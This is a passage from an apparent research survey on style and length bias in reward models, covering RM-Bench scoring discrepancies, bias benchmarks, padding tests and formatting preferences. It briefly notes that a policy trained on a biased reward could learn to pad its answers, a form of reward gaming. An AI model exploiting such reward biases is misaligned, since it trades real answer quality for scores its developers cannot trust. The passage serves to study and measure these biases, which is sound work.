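The 2024 paper gives the four domains equal weight, and Wang and colleagues say that the official scoring code does too. *BiasReducer* weights each domain by its number of prompts, so math and safety make up 73% of the score, and InternLM2-7B is strong in both. Weighting its domain scores equally gives 46.9%, close to the original 45.1%. The remaining difference may come from how each paper combines the two kinds of safety prompt.

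Prompt weighting also explains the 12-point disagreement over InternLM2-20B's hard accuracy. Weighting the 2024 domain scores by number of prompts gives the model 80.3% on easy pairs, 74.4% on normal ones and 62.3% on hard ones, all within a point of Kunlun's figures. Kunlun's 59.7% for its own 1.7-billion-parameter model is also much closer to the prompt-weighted 60.0% than to the domain average of 54.9%. Kunlun therefore seems to have averaged over prompts, at least for the models it ran itself. Its table lists Nemotron-340B with exactly the scores from the 2024 paper, so the table probably mixes the two methods.

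As a result, the second-generation scores look too high next to the 2024 scores, by about five points of hard accuracy for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Comparing the second-generation scores with Kunlun's own figures for the older Skywork models should avoid most of this problem.

The first-generation 8-billion-parameter Skywork model got between 28% and 34% of hard pairs right in chat, math and code. Its 1.7-billion-parameter successor gets about half of them right in math and code but only 31.5% in chat. The successor's overall score of about 60% doesn't reflect this lack of visible progress in chat, though its true accuracy there may be higher because some of the official chat labels are doubtful.

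One figure in Kunlun's table looks like a mistake. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has a reported easy accuracy of 70.5%, normal accuracy of 74.2% and hard accuracy of 49.3%. A preference for rich or plain style should push either the easy or the hard score above the normal one, but both are below it. The margin formula predicts a normal accuracy of 60.3% from the easy and hard scores, 14 points below the reported figure. For every model in the first table, the prediction is within three points of the reported figure.

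The model's predecessor, v0.1, has prompt-weighted accuracies of about 89.7% on easy pairs, 76.0% on normal pairs and 51.3% on hard pairs. It scores two points higher than v0.2 on normal and hard pairs, but 19 points higher on easy pairs. Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma model on the same v0.2 preference data and got 87.6% on easy pairs. The 70.5% reported for v0.2 on easy pairs most likely has a wrong digit and should be something like 90.5%, though an error in the evaluation is also possible.

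If the correct figure is 90.5%, v0.2's RM-Bench average rises from 64.7 to 71.3, and its mean on the six newer benchmarks rises from 65.1 to 66.2. The v0.1 model's mean is 66.4, so the apparent decline after retraining would shrink from 1.3 points to 0.2. v0.2 is therefore weak evidence that a higher leaderboard score can go with worse results elsewhere.

Smaller inconsistencies in the Kunlun paper are a reason for caution about score differences of two or three points. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 75.4 on RM-Bench in one table and 73.8 in another, and BTRM-Qwen2-7B scores 69.4 and 72.3.

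### Why one Llama model stands out

The 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 models were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs with the same loss, yet Llama's hard accuracy is 16 points higher. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model are almost tied, but increasing the size to 8 billion parameters adds 18.7 points for Llama and only 2.2 for Qwen3.

The base model is probably part of the explanation. Kunlun also trained reward models on other bases with its curated data. On RM-Bench overall, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters scored 86.1 and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion scored 79.6, compared with 92.8 for the Llama model and 82.6 for the Qwen3 model. Both Qwen-based models therefore trail the Llama and Gemma models. The Llama model leads its Qwen3 counterpart by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and by 2.7 to 8.3 points on Kunlun's other six benchmarks.

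Overlap between the training data and the test could also raise the scores. RM-Bench takes many of its prompts from public collections, including AlpacaEval for chat and MATH for mathematics. Malik and colleagues note that most earlier reward-model benchmarks reuse prompts this way, which risks contamination. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) raises the same concern about RewardBench and RM-Bench because they contain AI-generated data.

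Kunlun checked for overlap twice. It first removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. RM-Bench's safety prompts average only 13 tokens, so many are too short to contain such a run. Kunlun then searched both prompts and responses for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, used a large Qwen3 model to dismiss common phrases, and found no further contamination. These checks should catch copied text but can miss paraphrases. No outside group seems to have published a comparison of the 26 million pairs with RM-Bench.

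Some indirect evidence suggests that the Llama models have learned how benchmarks of this kind label their answers. Kunlun pooled the verdicts of all the language models that had helped label its data. This panel scored 89.0 on RM-Bench, below the standard Llama model (92.8) and the experimental one (96.0), but it beat both on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, which also test whether a scorer can recognise correct answers. Human guidance during labelling could have made the reward models better than the panel, but it is not obvious why that would help on RM-Bench and not the other two.

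Land and Bikel found that the standard Llama model agrees with suspect labels about twice as often as comparable models, which supports the same conclusion. They flagged about 8% of RM-Bench's hard pairs, weighted by prompts. If all those labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 92%, slightly less than the experimental model's 93.5%. Some flagged labels are surely right, so a perfect judge may score a little higher, but a model this close to that score is either almost flawless or agreeing with some bad labels.

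None of this proves that test questions leaked into training. Overlap alone also wouldn't explain the difference between the Llama and Qwen3 models, which were trained on the same data, unless the Llama model memorized more of it. Still, the top RM-Bench scores are weaker evidence of resistance to style bias than they appear.

### Pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer

RM-Bench uses GPT-4o to rewrite its answers, so a model could do well by adapting to that kind of rewriting. *BiasReducer* introduces Arena-StyleConflict, a test without rewrites. It comes from a public set of 140,000 comparisons in which people voted for one of two chatbot answers.

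The team kept English, single-turn conversations that did not involve code and had a clear winner. From these, it selected pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. The final test has 1,000 pairs, and a reward model is correct when it ranks the voter's choice higher.

The table shows the scores of the five unedited models on three tests. RM-Mistral-7B and the two GRM models come from other open reward-model projects.

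| Model | RM-Bench hard, by prompt | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 22.9 | 73.9 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 | 34.1 | 70.1 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 20.3 | 63.2 |

The second-generation Skywork model has the best hard accuracy on RM-Bench but agrees with the voters on only 22.9% of the Arena pairs. The way the team selected the pairs makes low scores likely even for a good model, so this score alone doesn't show that the model prefers length to quality in the other 77%.

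Suppose one answer is clearly longer in each of 100 pairs, the longer answer is better in 80 of them, and voters pick the better answer 70% of the time, regardless of length. Voters will choose the shorter answer 38 times, including 14 times when it is better (70% of 20) and 24 times when it is worse (30% of 80). A test built from those 38 votes would give a perfect judge of quality a score of 14 out of 38, or 37%.

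These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. When longer answers are usually better and votes are noisy, many of the votes for the shorter answer will be mistakes. A low score on a test built from those votes is evidence of bias only if it is low relative to a good judge's score, and nobody knows what a good judge would score on this test.

Comparisons between models are more informative, because all five scored the same pairs. The Skywork model scored the longer answer higher in about 77% of them and InternLM2-7B in about 49%, a difference far too large to be sampling error. InternLM2-7B may not be a better judge, though, since choosing at random would also favor the longer answer about half the time.

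A mirror set would help to settle this. It would contain pairs from the same source in which people preferred the longer answer, and the longer answer would again have at least as much markdown. Random guessing would score 50% on both sets, while a model that always chose the longer answer would score 0% on the original set and 100% on the mirror set. If the Skywork model scored 95% on the mirror set, it would be choosing the longer answer more often when voters preferred it, which would show some sensitivity to their preferences. If it scored 77%, it would be choosing the longer answer equally often regardless of which answer voters preferred.

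Kunlun's results on the human-preference half of PPE are a rough substitute. These 16,000 pairs also come from people comparing chatbots, but they aren't limited to votes for the shorter answer. The Skywork model agrees with 67.6% of the votes and InternLM2-7B with 62.1%. The Skywork model probably does well enough when people prefer the longer answer to outweigh its errors when they don't. A developer might reasonably choose it to predict ordinary votes, but the 22.9% is more of a concern for someone who wants to stop a policy from padding its answers.

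Each of the 1,097 items in *RMGAP* (2026) has four responses in different styles, and each response is the preferred one for its own group of three equivalent prompts. A reward model that always favoured the same style would choose correctly for only one of the four groups. This balanced design tests whether a model adapts to what the user wants, which can't be tested if the plain answer is always preferred.

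InternLM2-7B's results also show that the style bias measured in chat depends on the test. The model gets only 19.1% of RM-Bench's hard chat pairs right, against 50.7% of the Arena pairs. In two of RM-Bench's three hard comparisons, the wrong chat answer averages at least ten times the length of the right one, while an Arena pair can qualify with a length ratio of 1.3. A preference for length too weak to decide such an Arena pair could still make the model choose the wrong answer in RM-Bench's more uneven pairs.

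### Attaching a misleading feature to an answer

On JudgeBiasBench the order of the two models reverses, with Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B at 73.9% and InternLM2-7B at 57.8%. Zhou, Huang and colleagues built this benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) by taking answer pairs that people had already compared and adding a feature irrelevant to quality. In one example, the question is whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, and the wrong answer might open with "Undoubtedly", cite an invented reference book, or use bold type and a heading.

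The benchmark covers 12 biases, with 500 pairs sampled for each. A strong language model then checks the altered pairs and removes any in which the change reversed which answer is better. *BiasReducer* uses only the seven biases that concern the surface of a response: length, invented authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery or agreement, emotional tone, and unnecessary detail.

Zhou and colleagues separate bias from error. If a judge accepts that the square root of 36 is 7, it may have failed at arithmetic. They therefore measure bias only on pairs that the judge got right before a feature was added, and count how often adding it changes the verdict.

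*BiasReducer* reports plain accuracy on the altered pairs, which depends both on how accurate a model was on the original pairs and on how often the added feature flips its correct verdicts. Suppose one model gets 85% of the original pairs right and the feature flips 13% of those verdicts, leaving it at about 74%. Another model starts at 68%, loses 15% of its correct verdicts and ends up at about 58%. The feature flips almost the same share of correct verdicts in both invented models, but their scores are 16 points apart, a gap similar to the one between the Skywork and InternLM2 models. The Skywork model's lead could therefore come largely from higher accuracy on the original pairs.

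Familiarity with the data might also help it. The original pairs come from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset that Kunlun also tested as training data. If the 26 million training pairs include material from HelpSteer3, Kunlun would have had no reason to remove it, since JudgeBiasBench did not yet exist.

The seven features also differ from what Arena-StyleConflict tests. A model could resist false authority and flattery but still strongly prefer longer answers, and a weighted average over the seven types would hide this. The reversal between the tests is therefore not a contradiction, but it means that accuracy on either test alone is a poor measure of general style bias.

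### Changing the style of both answers

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a change in wording or presentation lowers a reward model's confidence in the better answer. It defines confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. This probability can fall without changing which answer the model scores higher, so it can pick up weaknesses that accuracy misses.

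One newer test applies ten changes to RM-Bench pairs. Five affect the prompt: added emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link, and typing errors. The other five affect the responses: synonyms, a longer version, a markdown version, a translation, and a translation that is also longer and formatted.

For each pair, the team subtracts the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If confidence falls by 0.05 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the effect size is 0.25. A negative effect size means confidence rose on average.

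The team uses a permutation test to check whether a drop could be due to chance. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the team randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed one. They also apply a correction to limit false positives from running ten tests on each model.

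The table gives the chat results for seven of the 26 audited models. Bold marks a statistically significant drop in confidence, and the last column counts these drops over all ten changes.

| Model | Longer | Markdown | Synonyms | Translation | Significant drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B (v0.1) | 0.06 | **0.23** | **0.38** | **0.46** | 8 |
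| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −0.04 | **0.26** | **0.44** | **0.44** | 6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.20 | −0.11 | **0.35** | **0.44** | 2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.38 | −0.49 | **0.45** | **0.55** | 6 |
| InternLM2-7B | −0.06 | 0.10 | **0.31** | **0.47** | 7 |
| InternLM2-20B | −0.06 | 0.00 | **0.20** | **0.52** | 6 |

The two second-generation models were more confident in the right answer when the responses were longer or in markdown, whereas markdown reduced the confidence of both first-generation Llama models. This supports the RM-Bench evidence of progress, although a longer answer can also make an error easier to spot by explaining it in more detail.

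Synonyms and translation still lower the confidence of most of these models, including the standard second-generation Llama model that leads on RM-Bench. Zang and colleagues suspect that reward models rely too much on matching words. They may be right, but replacing a technical term with a near-synonym can make a true sentence in a factual answer false, and some loss of confidence would then be appropriate.

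The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model shows no significant drops, yet it gets only 42.1% of RM-Bench's hard pairs right. One reason is that *Reward Auditor* changes the style of the chosen and rejected responses together. If markdown adds two points to every answer's score, the difference between the two scores stays the same, so a strong preference for markdown can go undetected. The audit measures whether a model can still tell good answers from bad ones in a new style, which is closer to RM-Bench's normal accuracy than to its hard accuracy.

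"No significant drops" also overstates this model's stability. All ten of its effects are positive, and several are larger than effects that are significant for other models. Its effects are probably not significant because the correction for multiple tests requires stronger evidence when a model has no very large effects.

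## Do the models prefer longer answers?

Open reward models from 2023 clearly preferred longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets, sampled eight answers to each prompt from a language model, and measured the correlation between reward and length within each set of eight. The average correlation was 0.72 for web questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for synthetic conversations, where 1 would mean that reward rises perfectly linearly with length. The training labels favoured length only mildly, since always picking the longer answer would have agreed with 56% to 63% of them.

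Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On web questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the real reward model.

It is harder to tell whether newer models prefer longer answers, because RM-Bench combines length with markdown and the Arena pairs include only cases where the shorter answer won the vote. A cleaner test would lengthen an answer without changing whether it is correct.

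### Padding a correct answer

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on five reward models. Three are second-generation Skywork models: the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and the Qwen3 versions with 8 and 0.6 billion parameters. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with RewardBench 2. The fifth is the OpenAssistant project's 2023 model, built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. None of the five is an InternLM2 model.

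The questions come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. The Stanford team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, compared the results with the known solution, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer per problem. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then rewrote each correct answer to be at least two to three times as long, adding explanation but keeping the result. These longer versions averaged 477 words.

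For each problem, each reward model compared the concise correct answer with the wrong one, and separately compared the padded correct answer with the same wrong one. A model that ranks answers mainly by correctness should do equally well on both comparisons.

| Model | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, padded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
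| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

In this test, DeBERTa can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length. Its 83.7% on padded answers is the highest score in the column because it prefers longer answers, and the longer answers there happen to be the correct ones.

The four newer models instead prefer shorter answers. In at least a quarter of the problems, the Ai2 model ranked the wrong answer below the concise correct answer but above the padded correct answer. The Skywork Llama model did this in at least one problem in thirteen.

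The margin calculation used for RM-Bench can measure padding and correctness on the same scale if the spread of reward differences is the same in both comparisons. Φ⁻¹ of the concise accuracy gives the correctness margin, and the change in Φ⁻¹ when the answer is padded gives the effect of padding. For the Ai2 model, correctness adds 0.89 and padding subtracts 0.73, about four-fifths as much. Padding subtracts a little under half the correctness margin for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and about a third for the Skywork Llama model. For DeBERTa, correctness adds almost nothing and padding adds 0.99.

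Fein and colleagues call the newer models' behaviour overcorrection. In their account, developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and ended up with a preference for short ones. This is plausible, but they didn't test versions of these models trained without the curation, so they can't confirm the cause. The three Skywork models also differ in how much they penalise padding, despite their shared training data.

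The test is incomplete because it padded only the correct answers. A model that penalizes padding should be more accurate than usual when only the wrong answer is padded, and a full test would weigh those gains against the losses in the table. The 8-billion-parameter model that expanded the solutions may also have introduced errors. Those errors probably don't explain most of the drop, though, because the Ai2 model's accuracy on padded answers rose to 75.5% when Fein and colleagues removed the part of its hidden state that tracks verbosity.

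### How one model can show both signs

The same audit found that longer answers tend to get higher rewards from all five models. Fein and colleagues scored the answers in RewardBench 2 and correlated reward with length across the whole set. The correlation was 0.267 for the Skywork Llama model and 0.611 for DeBERTa. But the Skywork model gives padded answers lower rewards, so its smaller correlation doesn't show that it has a weaker version of DeBERTa's bias.

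The RewardBench 2 figures are pooled correlations, which put answers to every prompt into one calculation. A within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt, and researchers then average the results over prompts. The two can have opposite signs, as in this invented example with three answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Short answer | Medium answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
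| What is the capital of Australia? | 10 words, reward 2.0 | 30 words, reward 1.5 | 50 words, reward 1.0 |
| How does a refrigerator work? | 210 words, reward 4.0 | 230 words, reward 3.5 | 250 words, reward 3.0 |

For both prompts, the score drops by half a point for every 20 extra words, so the within-prompt correlation between length and score is −1. The pooled correlation over all six answers is +0.85 because the refrigerator answers are longer and also score higher. The model scores the shortest answer to each prompt highest, but someone who saw only the pooled correlation would conclude that it favors longer answers.

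The higher scores for the refrigerator answers may not mean anything, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. Subtracting four points from every refrigerator answer would leave the rankings within each prompt unchanged but move the pooled correlation from +0.85 to −0.97. More generally, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), adding a constant that depends only on the prompt changes pooled measures of how much a reward model relies on a feature, but not the policy that is optimal under that reward.

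Pooling answers across prompts makes the link between reward and length look much stronger. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The correlation between reward and length, averaged over the five reward models and ignoring sign, was 0.316 when all the answers were pooled. It was 0.10, about two-thirds lower, when the same answers and scores were compared only within each prompt.

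The next table adds the within-prompt correlations for each model, including those for 64 answers to each of 807 GSM8K problems. The RewardBench 2 column uses ranks and the other two use raw values, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
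| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

All these within-prompt figures are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023, although the prompts and answers differ. Within-prompt correlation is the more relevant measure for best-of-N selection because all candidates answer the same prompt.

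Pooling answers across prompts only partly explains the Skywork Llama model's correlation between length and score. Within prompts, the correlation is smaller but still positive, at 0.134 on everyday instructions and 0.022 on maths, so among ordinary answers to the same question, the model tends to score longer ones slightly higher. It penalises length only when someone pads a finished solution.

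The likely reason is that extra length can add either content or padding, and a reward model can score the first higher and the second lower. When a language model answers the same question 64 times, the longer answers often cover more. Rewriting a complete maths solution to triple its length mostly adds repetition. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o made the short answers by cutting down detailed ones, and the second-generation Skywork models tend to score the fuller versions higher, which fits this explanation.

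The near-zero correlations for GSM8K could still reflect a small preference for length. In the padding test, wrong answers were about 7% longer than concise correct ones. If the 64 sampled answers follow the same pattern, a model that gave wrong answers lower scores and ignored length would show a slightly negative correlation.

*PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, reports both kinds of measurement for 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The pooled correlation between reward and length was 0.31. The reward model chose the longest of the five answers for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Length, or something correlated with it, therefore had some influence, but the model chose a shorter answer for more than two-thirds of prompts.

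A correlation also assumes a linear relationship between length and reward, which may be wrong. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on dialogue data and fitted a small network to predict the models' scores from length alone. The predicted reward rose steeply with length for short answers, levelled off for longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. A model with this pattern could look strongly biased on a test with short answers and neutral on a test with long ones.

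### Whether marking down padding is a mistake

Readers of a 477-word answer to a school maths problem may think the newer models are right. The padding wastes their time, and a policy that learned to write this way would be worse.

Fein and colleagues don't dispute this. Their standard allows length to matter, but verbosity alone should not make a model prefer an incorrect answer. A reward model can give a concise correct solution 3.0 and a padded correct one 2.5 without harm if the wrong answer gets 1.0. The penalty for padding becomes a problem when it exceeds the reward for being right.

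*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) gives explicit rules for these cases. Choosing the answer with better content is acceptable whatever its length. Choosing a longer answer with the same or worse content counts as length bias. Choosing a shorter answer with worse content, which is the newer models' mistake on GSM8K, counts only as implausible. A test built on these rules would detect DeBERTa's bias but would have no specific label for the Ai2 model's. The rules also count choosing the shorter of two equally good answers as implausible, though many readers prefer the shorter one.

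Kim and colleagues tested for length bias by changing an answer's length while keeping its content fixed, then checking whether the model's choice reversed. They ran this check on 49,861 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, using a reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B, and classed 47% of the pairs as length-biased. This result is weak evidence about the top-ranked models because it comes from a small, older model and from pairs selected for a length difference.

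Lamparth and colleagues use "overcorrection" more strictly, to mean a correction that makes the trained policy's answers worse without shifting the policy towards some other spurious feature. The GSM8K test involves no policy training, so it can show that a reward model has a reversed length preference but not that this preference makes a policy's answers worse. The near-zero correlations on ordinary GSM8K answers suggest that the length penalty rarely matters until a policy starts to pad its answers.

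### When a longer answer is better

Much of the disagreement about length comes from treating it as a single property. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides the perceived quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which the team estimated with conditional entropy, a statistical measure that repetition does not increase. Fein and colleagues call information mass "information density".

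Hu and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-4 compare altered answers with its ordinary ones. Answers pasted three times, which added length but no information, lost more often than they won. Brief answers and those filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost, while answers that covered the topic more thoroughly won. By this reasoning, a good judge should mark down the padded GSM8K solutions, because they add many words and little information.

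More information didn't help indefinitely. When the team asked GPT-4 for answers in set word ranges, the win rate against its ordinary answers, which average 364 words, rose and then fell:

| Average length (words) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

Entropy kept rising in the last row, so the team attributes the drop to lower desirability, such as weaker consistency. Entropy is an imperfect proxy for useful information, since an invented fact can raise it as much as a true one.

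People showed a similar preference. In a study of 25 participants who worked in technology or research, detailed answers beat ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, while concise answers beat them only 10.8% of the time. When Hu and colleagues instead compared each answer with one of similar length, the win rates were 56.0% and 29.6%. Length, or the information that comes with it, accounted for a good part of the original result. The study can't separate a sensible preference for information from the participants' own length bias.

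These human votes help interpret the one InternLM2 result in the paper. Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models, and all ten scored the concise answers lowest and the detailed answers highest. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward gave average scores of 0.43, 1.56 and 2.42. The team presents this as length bias, but the detailed answers also contain more information, so the order alone doesn't establish that the models reward length itself.

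As a rough check, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the model's score gaps into preference rates. The model would favor the detailed answer over the ordinary one 70% of the time, somewhat above the participants' 61.6%, and the concise answer over the ordinary one 24% of the time, well above their 10.8%. By this measure, the model favored detail a little more than people did and penalized brevity less, so its length bias does not look severe, at least for this kind of prompt.

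How much length should count also depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model should treat length-sensitive and length-neutral questions differently. Their example of a length-sensitive question is a request to explain something "like I'm five", where people tend to want a fuller answer. Their length-neutral example asks what gives garlic its spice, where people want the answer and little else.

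In their experiment, a standard reward model trained on web questions had a reward-length correlation of 0.51. It failed on 64% of the length-neutral pairs but only 19% of the length-sensitive ones. Retraining on data balanced by length lowered the correlation to −0.11 and cut failures on length-neutral pairs to 37%, but failures on length-sensitive pairs rose to 44%. Overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1% because the balanced model had lost length as a cue, which was often useful.

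However, Bu and colleagues called a pair length-neutral if the chosen answer was the shorter one and length-sensitive otherwise. The names suggest that they sorted the questions by the kind of answer each called for, which they did not do. A vote for a rambling answer to the garlic question would count as length-sensitive, even if the voter had only been impressed by its size. The failure rates show that the balanced model agreed less often with votes for longer answers, but not how many of those votes were right.

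Forum posts in the same paper give better evidence that the question matters. Bu and colleagues found that how strongly people's ratings followed length varied between forums about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, so a fixed bonus or penalty for length can't match all of them. Lamparth and colleagues use a similar idea in their definition of a spurious feature. They call a feature spurious only if it adds no information about an answer's true quality once the prompt and the other measured features are known. Length often isn't spurious by this definition, because the other measured features rarely capture everything that a longer answer adds.

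## Markdown, lists and familiar phrasing

RM-Bench's markdown answers are also its longest, so its style gap doesn't show whether a model favours markdown or length. To separate the two preferences, an experimenter needs two answers with the same words, one formatted and one plain.

Two of RM-Bench's nine comparisons come close to isolating the effect of markdown. The first pairs a correct answer in detailed plain text with a wrong answer in markdown, and the second pairs a correct answer in markdown with a wrong answer in detailed plain text. If a model does much better on the second, markdown is probably affecting its choices. But Liu and colleagues report the Skywork and InternLM2 results as averages over three comparisons, which mix markdown with large changes in length. The detailed plain-text and markdown answers are also close in length only for code.

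### The same answer with and without bold type

A stricter test is to delete one feature and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Lists to Emojis* for bold type, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are". They took prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, and had several open language models respond. For each feature, they removed it from answers that contained it, which gave 200 matched pairs.

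The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half. A judge with no preference should score about 50, and with 200 pairs, any score from 43 to 57 could be due to chance.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
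| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

The first three are reward models that score each answer separately. The pairwise model compares two answers directly, and the last two judges write their verdicts as text. Skywork-Critic comes from Kunlun but is not one of the Skywork-Reward models. Zhang's team did not test any InternLM2 model.

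All six judges favoured bold type, but the three reward models all chose the version without exclamation marks more often, and FsfairX chose the version without emoji in 85% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues also tested Zephyr, a DPO-trained chat model, which preferred answers without bold type. Zephyr's result for lists is unclear because the paper gives 50% in one table and 82% in another.

Like pairwise accuracy, these percentages show the direction of a preference but not its size. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo could declare a tie, and did for 53% of the list pairs. Its 75.8% for lists therefore isn't comparable with the 68.5% for FsfairX.

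Even a small preference can decide a close comparison. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used FsfairX to score two answers about why leaves change colour. A long answer with bold type, which attributes the change to an invented "autumn hormone", scored −3.0312. A short, plain, correct one scored −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference gives the wrong answer a 50.4% probability of being preferred. The difference of 1/64 is also the smallest possible step between scores of this size in bfloat16, a low-precision number format often used to run these models, so the example is close to a tie. Because the two answers also differ in length, the example doesn't isolate the effect of the bold type.

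The same paper shows why matched pairs matter. In the matched test, FsfairX chose the version without exclamation marks 71.5% of the time. Shinoda and colleagues also divided RewardBench pairs by which answer had more exclamation marks, and those results alone would suggest the opposite preference. FsfairX got 90.8% right when the better answer had more of them and 71.1% right when it had fewer. Exclamation marks in RewardBench probably go along with something else that affects the score or the difficulty of the pair. A similar split by bold type is even less informative, because the percentages for pairs whose better answer had less bold type are all 66.7 or 100, which could come from as few as three pairs.

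Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested seven formatting features on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Three language models from different companies each made minimal edits to add or remove a feature, so that the result was less likely to come from one editor's quirks. The team then averaged the reward differences between matched versions to measure both the size and direction of the preference.

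On 512 prompts from a broad mix of datasets, the model favoured only bold type. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Numbered steps suit instructions, so the preference for lists looks at least partly sensible. A preference for bold type on prompts of every kind is harder to defend, although bolding can help a reader find the main point of a long answer.

### Formatting that readers like too

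Whether a preference for lists is a mistake depends on what readers want, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They tested four reward models trained on Kunlun's public v0.2 preference data: two first-generation Skywork models (the 27-billion-parameter Gemma version and the 8-billion-parameter Llama version) and two smaller models from the GRM project. The main results are averages over all four, so they don't show whether the Skywork models differ from the others. They did not test any InternLM2 models.

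In the experiment, GPT-4o answers a question, then rewrites its answer to strengthen one feature, such as technical jargon. It then rewrites that version to remove the jargon. The reward model compares the two rewrites, not the original answer. Any accidental effect of rewriting, such as smoother sentences, should then appear in both versions and mostly cancel out.

The team used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena for structure, jargon and length. It used 100 questions about research on language processing, most of them written by people, for vagueness. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. The annotators were paid online workers, except for vagueness, where three of the paper's authors judged the pairs because the questions needed expertise.

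The paper reports two measures. Skew is how often the reward model chooses the answer altered to have more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

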